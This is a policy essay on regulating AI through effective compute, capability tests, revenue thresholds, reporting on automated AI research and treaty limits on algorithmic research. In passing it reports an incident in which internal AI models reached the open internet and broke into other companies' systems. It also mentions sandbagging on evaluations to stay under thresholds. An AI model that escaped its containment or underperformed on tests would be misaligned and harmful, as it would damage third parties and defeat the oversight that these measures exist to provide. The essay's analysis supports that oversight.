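Effective compute depends on a measure of performance, and researchers have not agreed on which one to use. Loss is easy to measure and falls smoothly as compute grows, but it is only loosely related to what a model can do in the world. A figure based on loss would therefore track risk about as well as a plain operation count, while appearing to track it better. Scores on tests of practical abilities are more closely related to risk, but they can jump suddenly. Regulators would also have to decide whether to measure before or after post-training and how to prompt the model, since many models score higher when asked to reason step by step.

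Small errors in measured performance can become large errors in effective compute. If loss follows the curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to small Transformers, the loss above a floor of 1.9 shrinks with the 0.094 power of compute. A reference model with a loss of 2.40 would then need four times as much compute to match a new model's loss of 2.34. A 1% error in measuring the new model's loss could lower that estimate to 2.3 times or raise it to 7.2 times. A company that always uses the same test text can measure loss much more precisely than that. A regulator would find such precision harder to achieve when comparing several companies, because their models learn from different text and split it into tokens differently.

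Another problem is that a developer can only forecast a model's performance before training it, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable. The developer could test its new methods in small runs and extrapolate, but two extrapolations from the same experiments can differ widely, as did the estimates of 2,800 and 14,000 for the Transformer's gain at 10^23 FLOP.

Effective compute is also easier to game than an operation count, because sandbagging on the chosen tests would lower the figure without making the model less dangerous.

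Finally, an inspector checking the figure needs access to the model and the reference method, and perhaps to the training recipe, as well as a cloud company's records. Publishing the figure could also reveal a trade secret. In the example above, a competitor who saw both numbers could divide 2 × 10^25 by 5 × 10^24 and learn that the company's methods were four times as efficient as the reference. The developer could instead report to the regulator in confidence, but Heim and Koessler doubt that regulators have the expertise to assess what they receive.

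### Does a basket of benchmarks help?

Heim and Koessler suggested that a standard basket of benchmarks could turn effective compute into something like GDP per capita for AI performance. In 2025, Ho, Denain and colleagues built a scale from 38 benchmarks that comes close to such a basket. It weakens the objection that nobody knows which test to use, and it makes gaming somewhat harder because deliberately failing one test has little effect on the total.

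The difficulty is in converting the score into compute. GPT-5 scores 2.65 on this scale and GPT-4.5 scores 2.09. Using the average slope from the three LLaMA families, GPT-5 has about 28 times the effective compute of GPT-4.5. Using the LLaMA 2 slope alone, it has 16 times as much, and using the LLaMA 3.1 slope, 106 times. GPT-5 already ranks higher on the scores alone, so a regulator who trusts the scale could set a threshold on it directly, at 2.5 for example, and avoid the uncertainty in the conversion.

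Using the scores directly would also reduce the trade secret problem, since a tester needs to use the model but not to see its code or training data. The timing objection is still as strong as it was in 2024, because nobody can run benchmarks on a model that does not exist yet.

### The 4x, 2x and 6x triggers

Three leading companies adopted effective compute for a narrower purpose, deciding when to test their own models. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments, Anthropic (2023) promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI planned to test at every twofold increase during training, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety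 Framework (May 2024) aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Over a hundredfold increase in effective compute, these intervals would have required six tests at OpenAI, three at Anthropic and two at Google DeepMind.

Heim and Koessler think effective compute is best suited to this use, which avoids several of their objections. A company can use its own last tested model as the reference. It has the code, data and earlier results, and doesn't have to show them to anyone. A mistake makes a test somewhat early or late, whereas the same mistake in a law could exempt a model altogether.

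Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger and planned to measure the increase on a weighted mix of material from relevant fields such as coding and science. In a footnote, Anthropic calls this an open research question and says it might replace the metric. Anthropic had no metric for the effect of post-training improvements, so it planned a new assessment after six months of them had accumulated. The fourfold trigger therefore leaves out post-training, which accounts for a large part of recent algorithmic progress.

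Anthropic lengthened the testing interval from three months to six because, it said, the shorter one made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. The 2024 policy also dropped a safety margin. In 2023 Anthropic had aimed to design tests that would give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a sixth of the dangerous level, so that fourfold growth between tests would not carry the model past that level unnoticed. A year later Anthropic acknowledged that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish this margin, and that its techniques could not predict such margins with confidence. A regulator with less access to the models would be unlikely to predict them better.

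The 2024 policy also used effective compute to define one of the dangers. It asked whether AI had greatly accelerated AI research, which it took to mean two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic estimated normal progress by multiplying three yearly factors:

4.2 (training compute) × 2.8 (algorithms) × 3 (post-training) ≈ 35

Two years at that pace give 35², or about 1,200, which the policy rounds to 1,000. Anthropic describes the post-training factor as an informal estimate, and the threshold depends heavily on it. A factor of 2 would give about 550, and a factor of 5 about 3,500.

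Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective since July, defines this danger as a doubling of the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. It uses effective compute only to illustrate the doubling: if compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, for a ninefold combined gain, a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain. For its capability thresholds in general, Anthropic now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models are safe, on the grounds that nobody can yet specify in advance which tests should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

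OpenAI also relies on judgements about capability. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's announcement of the April 2025 version, describes "Capabilities Reports" that assess whether a model has crossed a threshold that poses risks. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders approve or reject them. Unlike that framework, OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers duties under certain laws, depends on the compute thresholds in those laws. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes Google DeepMind's framework, like the other two, as one in which capability thresholds trigger stronger security and controls on deployment.

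### Testing what a model can do

These company policies have influenced legislation. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, 11 other companies have adopted similar frameworks, and the frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Lawmakers could go further and use capability to decide which models a law covers.

A capability test picks up algorithmic advances without anyone having to measure them, choose a reference method or separate algorithms from data. If a developer improves a model with a new architecture, cleaner data or longer reasoning, the score rises.

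The main difficulty is proving that a model lacks a capability. A low score may only mean that the tester failed to bring the capability out. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company judged that it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. An inexperienced regulator could leave out the same techniques, and a developer who wanted a low score could do so deliberately.

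Better models have not made these judgements easier. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling out the threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Given this doubt, it wrote a report on the risk of sabotage anyway. A company can apply its own rules this cautiously, but a court deciding whether to uphold a fine needs to know whether the duty applied.

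Capability tests also miss dangers that nobody has thought to test for, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI training, rejects them as the main trigger. It would use them to adjust a compute threshold over time. If models just below the threshold began to pass a test for a dangerous capability, the regulator would have a reason to lower the threshold. This seems better than adjusting it with a formula based on average algorithmic progress, because it relies on observed models and doesn't need a yearly rate.

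How accurate a criterion must be depends on the rule it triggers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a duty to register a model places little burden on a developer, so a rough proxy is good enough to decide who must register. A ban on releasing certain models requires weighing benefits and drawbacks more carefully. The paper adds that cost and compute may be the only tenable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) likewise finds thresholds based on evaluation results promising but impractical in some respects. However, it also advises against using training compute alone.

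### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

The EU AI Act already has a mixed criterion for models below its compute threshold. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that meet the main test. Annex XIII lists what it must consider:

- the number of parameters;
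- the quality or size of the dataset;
- training compute;
- the types of input and output, such as text or images;
- capabilities, as shown by benchmarks and evaluations;
- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end users.

The criterion on capabilities already accounts for better algorithms, so the Commission does not have to score the algorithms themselves. Two of the criteria concern use, which matters because a moderately capable model that millions of people rely on can do more damage when it fails than a more capable one that few people use.

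The Annex does not weight the seven items, and a model need not meet all of them. This makes designation hard to game, because developers have no single number to stay under. But they also cannot tell before training whether the Commission will designate their model. Some items can also be misleading, such as the parameter count of a mixture-of-experts model like DeepSeek-V3.

The Commission can verify some designation criteria more easily than others. It can count business users from a provider's records and run benchmarks itself, but it has no objective scale for data quality. Designation therefore depends on the Commission noticing the model and having enough technical staff to assess it.

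### Covering companies instead of models

A law could instead apply to developers whose annual revenue or spending on AI research exceeds a set amount. It would cover every model such a company trains, including one that uses a secret new algorithm and little compute. The company would know its obligations before training began. Revenue is easy to verify because large companies usually have audited accounts. Research spending is harder to verify, since accountants would need rules for dividing the cost of chips that a company uses both for experiments and to serve customers.

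*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cautions against general company-based thresholds. It gives DeepSeek as an example of a small developer that can build an influential and potentially risky model, and notes that a revenue test could also cover a huge company in another industry that is only trying out AI. Counting only spending on AI would largely solve the revenue test's problem, but would still miss small developers with risky models. Algorithmic progress widens this gap, because a company-based rule covers the large developers that make an advance but not the smaller ones that can later copy it cheaply.

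Developers could also divide their work among several companies to stay below a revenue limit, unless the law counts affiliates' revenue, as California's SB 53 does. Even SB 53 does not rely on revenue alone, since a developer must also cross the compute threshold.

Heim and Koessler rated effective compute and capability evaluations on most of the tests for a legal criterion. They did not rate Annex XIII as a whole or a developer's finances, so the last two columns of the table describe how each would perform.

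| Test | Effective compute | Capability evaluations | Annex XIII | Developer's revenue or AI spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks risk | Medium to high | Medium to high | Can consider capability and reach together | Weakly; misses small developers |
| Clear in law | Only with a fixed reference method and tests | Only with fixed tests and rules for running them | Clear list, but no weights | Revenue yes; AI spending needs accounting rules |
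| Ease of measurement | Medium | Medium | Easy for users, hard for data quality | Easy for revenue |
| Difficulty of gaming | Medium | Low to medium | Fairly high, as there is no single limit | Depends on how the law treats affiliates |
| Known before training | No | No | No, except for planned size and compute | Yes |
| Outsiders can verify | Medium | Medium | Partly | Yes, from audited accounts |
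| Covers better algorithms | Yes, by measuring their effect | Yes, without measuring them | Yes, through capabilities | Only at companies above the limit |

A criterion that captures better algorithms well usually can't be measured early, because algorithms matter through their effect on a model, and that effect appears only once the model exists. Heim and Koessler therefore suggest combining the compute filter with capability evaluations or the number of users.

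### DeepSeek-R1 under each rule

R1, a leading reasoning model when DeepSeek released it in January 2025, took about 4.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, counting both V3's training and the estimated post-training. That is less than half the EU's threshold, so a plain count would have exempted R1. (The Act's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025, so the comparison is hypothetical.)

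Effective compute could have put R1 on either side of the threshold, depending on how it was measured. On a test of text prediction, R1 would probably have scored little better than V3, because reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming does not teach a model to predict ordinary web pages. On a mathematics test, the gain would have been large. A regulator might have avoided choosing a test by applying an average rate of algorithmic progress from December 2023, when EU negotiators agreed on the threshold. But published estimates support gains of twofold, 2.7-fold and tenfold a year. At twofold, R1's effective compute would be 8.7 × 10^24, just below the threshold. At 2.7-fold it would be 1.2 × 10^25, just above it, and at tenfold about 5 × 10^25.

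A revenue test set at California's $500 million would probably have missed DeepSeek, although it would have covered Google if Google had released an identical model. Under Annex XIII, the Commission could have cited R1's capabilities, size and rapidly growing number of users as grounds for designation. But DeepSeek published the weights on the day of release, and a later designation could not have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

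A capability threshold would also have covered R1, if someone had tested it before release. The law would have needed a way to decide which developers must run the tests. A compute filter at 10^24 FLOP would have required DeepSeek to test R1, but it would also have required tests of many weaker models, including Falcon 180B, most of which would presumably have fallen below the capability threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer could have trained a model as good as R1 with less than 10^24 FLOP about 15 months later, and the filter would have missed it.

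## Can governments track the pace of algorithmic research?

If methods improved tenfold a year rather than threefold, a compute filter at 10^24 FLOP would start to miss new models as good as R1 after about seven months instead of 15. Both figures assume a steady rate, but most of the estimates behind them come from years when people did nearly all of the research. AI systems now do part of it, and if they make it faster, a regulator who measured last year's rate perfectly would still be wrong about next year's. Regulators therefore have a reason to track how fast companies find new methods, as well as which methods went into a given model.

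### When models help to build models

The concern is a feedback loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute, that model does more of the research, and the research produces better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, works out when progress would keep accelerating through this loop even if a company added no staff or chips.

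The loop does not guarantee acceleration, because new ideas usually become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities, and progress accelerates by itself only if the result is above 1:

- the return to research, which is how fast algorithmic efficiency grows relative to research effort;
- how much research effort rises when a company's AI becomes more capable;
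- how much capability rises when algorithms become more efficient.

Research effort combines staff, chips for experiments and chips for running AI researchers, weighted by the company's spending on each. The last two quantities are elasticities, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%.

For the first quantity, the paper assumes that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. For the third, it uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and gets about 6.5. The second quantity must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. This means that a model scoring one point higher on the index, the difference between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make research about 15% more productive.

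The actual gain has probably been less than 15% a point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. That works out to a compound gain of about 9% a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated it. They conclude that progress is not yet accelerating by itself, although the gain per point seems to be rising.

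That conclusion depends on the uncertain rate of algorithmic progress. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% a point, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may be more than tripling each year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

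AI could also speed up only some of the research, such as the engineering that keeps chips in use, and the gains from that work are limited. METR found a similar limit when it had agents work on the NanoGPT speedrun. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up, and extra spending on them kept producing improvements for longer. A shortage of chips for experiments could weaken the loop too.

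### What Anthropic and OpenAI count

Outsiders can test a released model, but those tests do not show how much it helps its developer's researchers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes this point and says that only evidence from inside AI companies can show the effect. Both Anthropic and OpenAI published such evidence in September 2026.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which the company calls a prototype, uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human involved). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says Claude "leads" at this level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development had reached AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had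 reached at least AL3, and none had reached AL5.

Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. The ratings of how much supervision a task needed might be wrong. Agents also tend to leave a fuller written record than people who settle something in conversation, which could inflate the agents' apparent share.

Even a correct rating would not show how much faster research has become. If Claude finished its 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If people spent the time they saved checking Claude's work, it might go no faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has already become the constraint at Anthropic. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.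 If writing code had taken half of a project's time, an eightfold speed-up in coding would make the project only 1.8 times as fast.

OpenAI measures how much its researchers use agents. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it has an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (each eight hours of running time) for every human workday. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. As eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the 3.1 figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

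Some of OpenAI's other figures come closer to measuring research results. Experiments per active researcher reached their highest level since tracking began in January 2025, though the company's supply of chips also grew. The share of tasks at which agents succeeded rose between January and July, according to an AI system that OpenAI used to judge them. However, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the agents' work.

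| Measure | Latest figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agents working at Anthropic | About 30,000 at any one time | Input to research |
| Agent-workdays at OpenAI | 3.1 per human workday | Input to research |
| Work that Claude leads at Anthropic | 26% | Division of work between people and AI |
| Experiments per researcher at OpenAI | Highest since January 2025 | Research activity |
| Training compute needed for a fixed score | Falls by a factor of 2 to 50 a year | Resulting efficiency |

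The last row comes from outside researchers. OpenAI's post gives no figure for how much more efficient its algorithms became, the information a regulator would most want when adjusting a compute threshold.

### Has progress doubled?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses a test based on results: a sustained doubling in the rate of AI progress counts as a danger if AI is the cause. To apply it, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI's help and separate that help from the effects of more chips and staff. It also has to wait to see whether the doubling lasts, and six months at double speed would already bring a year's worth of normal progress.

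The evidence conflicts even on whether AI progress has recently sped up. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, says Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that the company's Mythos models started a new, faster trend. Epoch AI's independent benchmarking showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier assessment of the risks of automated research, in the company's February 2026 risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the model provided little evidence, partly because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. Earlier METR research had also found that people have trouble answering such surveys accurately. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before it could do all of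 it.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* came out in May but covers only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had already published its system card for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. A regulator who relied on reviews like this would often be assessing the previous model.

### The data that companies could provide

The data are weakest for the second of the three quantities, how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues have almost no evidence for it, because existing studies compare people working with and without AI, while the formula requires the effect of a slightly better model. They list the figures that would help estimate it.

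| Quantity | What outsiders know | What companies could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from about 3 to 10 times a year | Training compute of models since 2024 |
| Research staff | Total staff at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year | Numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Compute for experiments | About 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, by one estimate | Spending by field and over time |
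| Compute for running AI researchers | Almost nothing | Spending by field and over time |
| Effect of AI on researchers' output | Surveys that report gains of 1.4 to 4 times | A randomised trial of the gain from a more capable model |

They also want post-training compute and efficiency measured at several scales, since gains may differ between small and large runs. Another proposed experiment would give research teams random amounts of staff and compute. Because this would be expensive, they suggest asking managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

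The fourth row of the table may be the most useful for the effort it takes to measure. Cunningham and colleagues show that, if a company spends its money efficiently, the missing quantity is the product of two numbers: the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers, and the value of a better model compared with more copies of the same one. They put the second number at 0.15 to 0.3, based on research from 2023. To reach the threshold of 0.15, a company would therefore have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI researchers.

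The same calculation casts some doubt on the estimate of 9% a point, because it would imply a share of 30% to 60%, and they believe the actual share is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This is only a rough check, since the 2023 research is old and combined results from different tasks and models. But a regulator could repeat it every quarter with one accounting figure from each company, without asking anyone to rate how much of a task the AI led.

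*When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that existing evidence is insufficient to measure or forecast automated AI research, and that almost all of it comes from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. It says better data would help, but warns that an extreme acceleration might still be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

### Proposals for reporting

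In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter rests on the claims that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow it down is a good response.

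The Institute for Progress examined these claims and found evidence for rapid progress towards automation, but much less for how far automation would speed up AI or how dangerous that would be. It therefore proposed 23 preparatory measures, which it chose partly because they would cost little, or bring other benefits, if the danger turned out to be small. The first is for companies to publish information about:

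- general AI capabilities and the science behind them;
- how well AI performs research tasks, such as debugging code and choosing between hypotheses;
- their own use of AI in research, including staff numbers, compute, human intervention and rates of discovery;
- how they manage the risks, and any incidents;
- the documents that describe how their models should behave.

The third category includes a breakdown of each company's progress in units of effective compute, with separate shares for pre-training, post-training, algorithms, data and distillation. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (Fist, Khan and colleagues), a shorter version of the institute's report, says that people outside the leading companies poorly understand how much each of these contributes. Companies have better data, but they would still struggle to separate algorithms from data and compute, and their breakdowns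 would be comparable only if they used the same reference method.

The institute does not want the law to require disclosure in the first three categories. It would limit legal duties to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents on model behaviour. OpenAI goes further on disclosure, saying that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist also called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown.

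The government would need staff to read the reports. The institute recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department. With that budget, the center could place its own staff inside AI companies. American reports would not cover Chinese developers, so the institute also wants US intelligence agencies to collect more information about Chinese companies' research.

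### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes teams with desks, badges, company laptops and nearly the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk staff. They would be free to publish what they find. *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* (Ghaffary) reports that they would come from several organisations.

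Such evaluators could address some of METR's objections. They could take a random sample of the tasks that Claude supposedly led, read the records, and ask the staff involved how much of the work they had done themselves. They could also notice a speed-up while it was happening, instead of reading about an older model months later.

But the arrangement is voluntary, and a company could end it or narrow the evaluators' access when a finding became inconvenient. A government can give inspectors a legal right to enter and ask questions, but it would probably still need to borrow experts from the same small group of organisations.

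Amodei also asked the US government for a waiver from competition law so that rival companies could discuss safety and coordinate. Companies that shared detailed research plans in these talks could use that information to compete less, so a government would have reason to mediate.

### What could a company hide?

A regulator could verify some of these figures from records companies already keep. Payrolls show how many people work in research, and usage logs show which jobs ran on which chips. The regulator would still need common definitions, such as who counts as a researcher. OpenAI, for example, counts anyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

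Ratings of who led a task are much easier to manipulate. If a law imposed extra duties once AI led half of a company's research, the company could add a brief human approval to many tasks and rate them AL3. A company raising money might instead exaggerate its automation. Companies can also choose a flattering period to report. Anthropic's figure of about 6% for the share of its AI research computing devoted to safety work comes from a single week in July.

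Totals can also hide important changes. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most advanced model at the time, because of evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. The following week, the compute used for reinforcement learning on models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed compute, so the total hardly changed. A regulator who received only the total would have missed one of the year's largest shifts in research.

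Outside benchmarks cover only the models that companies let outsiders test. A company could use a much better model internally for months and publish nothing about it. The institute's list therefore includes the gap in capability between a company's internal models and its public ones.

Disclosure could also help rivals. The institute thinks the risk is manageable for general facts about the science, since the leading American and Chinese companies probably know most of them already. It accepts that some breakthroughs should stay out of public reports, and that particularly sensitive information may be suitable to share only with the government.

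Even spending figures can be commercially sensitive. Cunningham and colleagues point out that they reflect what a company believes about the value of each input, which makes them useful to a regulator but also interesting to competitors. If the figures were public and a leading company suddenly moved a third of its research budget from experiments to AI researchers, its rivals would learn that it expected to benefit from the change. Companies could avoid this by reporting confidentially to the regulator, which could publish combined figures for the industry after a delay. But with only a handful of companies in the total, each could subtract its own figure and learn something about the others.

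### What the law requires

As of August 2026, US federal and state law required very little public disclosure in the institute's first three categories. In January 2024, the federal government used emergency powers to gather information privately from leading developers. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to publish safety frameworks that also cover models they use only internally. Neither law requires disclosures specific to automated research. The institute says that neither would have required OpenAI to disclose the July 2026 incident in which its internal models reached the open internet and broke into other companies' systems. SB 53 protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a catastrophic danger, so a regulator might first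 hear of a sudden acceleration in research from an employee.

In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to test the models, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against cyberattack, and report serious incidents. A provider might have to mention automated research in its risk assessment, but the article does not require providers to report how quickly their algorithms are improving.

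Two bills in the US Congress come closer to tracking the pace of algorithmic research. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have developers send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June, would require a report when an internal model shows, unprompted, that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. A regulator applying that bill would have to decide how much acceleration is material, and would need an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without the model.

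## Can the discovery and spread of algorithms be restricted?

Governments can control advanced chips because chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Once discovered, an algorithm has none of these properties. Even an advance as valuable as Chinchilla rebalancing can be stated in one sentence: as compute grows, a model's size and the amount of its training text should increase in equal proportion. Anyone can copy that sentence for free, and engineers who change jobs will still know it.

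Other people can also discover the same idea independently. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, worked out what was essentially the RSA cipher. The agency kept it secret, and three researchers at MIT published the cipher in 1977 without knowing of his work. In AI the gap can be much shorter. OpenAI did not publish its method for training o1, but DeepSeek published one for a comparable model four months after o1's preview. DeepSeek had an advantage over the MIT researchers, since o1 had already shown that the approach worked.

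A government could try to stop people from discovering new algorithms or to keep existing ones from spreading. Limits on discovery would be far more intrusive, and no country has adopted them for AI.

### A treaty against better algorithms

The most detailed proposal comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They think such AI could cause human extinction. The halt would last until researchers could build it safely, possibly for decades.

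The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to place it in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one, so leaving smaller clusters unmonitored seems fairly safe for now.

As algorithms improve, the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored shrinks. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, so a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor consumer computers, which they doubt is possible and think would be wrong anyway. A single discovery could also bring several years of progress at once, with little warning,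 and an approach other than deep learning might need far less compute from the start.

A fixed compute cap cannot hold capability constant while methods improve, but under such a cap they may improve more slowly than threefold a year. If many innovations pay off mainly in large training runs, banning those runs would slow progress. Forethought estimates a 155-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP, which is about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, the limit would have to shrink from 16 chips to one in about four and a half years, compared with two and a half at threefold a year. The cap would last longer but would still fail well before the end of a decades-long halt.

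The draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically cut the compute it needs;
- methods for training a model on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or for evading the compute limits;
- better ways of manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would sort this research into "controlled" work, which governments would monitor, and "prohibited" work. No country could fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities.

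Barnett, who helped draft the treaty, argues for acting early. *The Closing Window* lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. It rates continued algorithmic progress "almost impossible" to reverse, but losing track of existing chips only "difficult" to reverse. The difference makes sense because police can seize a smuggled chip, but nobody can withdraw a published method. Even a perfectly enforced ban would not undo earlier advances.

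### Finding a forbidden experiment

Scher and colleagues think monitoring is feasible because few people can advance the state of the art. They put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and attendance at the main AI conferences at about 70,000, although millions know the basics. They propose that each country set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers in related fields, punish violations and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations whose permitted work resembles the banned research. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad.

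*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help. Some are familiar, such as search warrants and rewards for informants. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays financial whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Others would need new technology. For example, an AI system could scan a company's code and report to inspectors only whether it contained a forbidden training method, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would still have to check that the company had submitted all of its code and hadn't tricked the system.

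Small experiments are the hardest to detect. Barnett estimates that about half of the innovations in his catalogue needed fewer than eight H100s, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small tests fail in large ones, so a secret group would eventually want more chips. If it used a monitored cluster, inspectors could review the training code for methods that nobody knew before the ban.

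This check looks like the most practical of the 28 because inspectors only have to notice that an idea is being used, not find out who had it or where. However, it cannot detect anything in a secret data centre, which Scher considers the hardest problem.

Scher also expects a ban to discourage most people from trying, and he informally guesses that effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain that now takes a year would take at least ten years. Progress would probably slow by less, since the people who carried on might include a government's best scientists, working on the most promising ideas.

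*The Closing Window* concludes that restrictions aimed at people become far less effective if AI systems can do the research themselves. An AI system has no job history for officials to follow, and its owner can copy it at will. Governments would then have to monitor what models were working on, including models that run on only a few chips. Scher sees one advantage, since close surveillance of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than surveillance of people.

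The treaty would also have to work between rivals. Under the draft, a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours of a request, up to 20 times a year. But each inspection requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could apparently block inspections of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse such inspections, yet no country has ever requested one. In practice, the United States and China would have to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies.

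Defenders of a ban point to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The precedent is only partly reassuring, because inspectors could count missiles, whereas a research programme may consist of a few dozen people and a small computing cluster. A government that was complying might also refuse to open its classified programmes, and its rivals could not tell whether it was cheating. Scher is uncertain how well countries could verify a ban.

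### Keeping methods secret

Companies already restrict the spread of algorithms for commercial reasons. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, size and training method. Scher suggests that if the leading developers neither published nor leaked their methods, everyone else would have to rely on openly available research, which is perhaps several months behind. Unlike a treaty, such secrecy requires no agreement with rivals or surveillance of the public.

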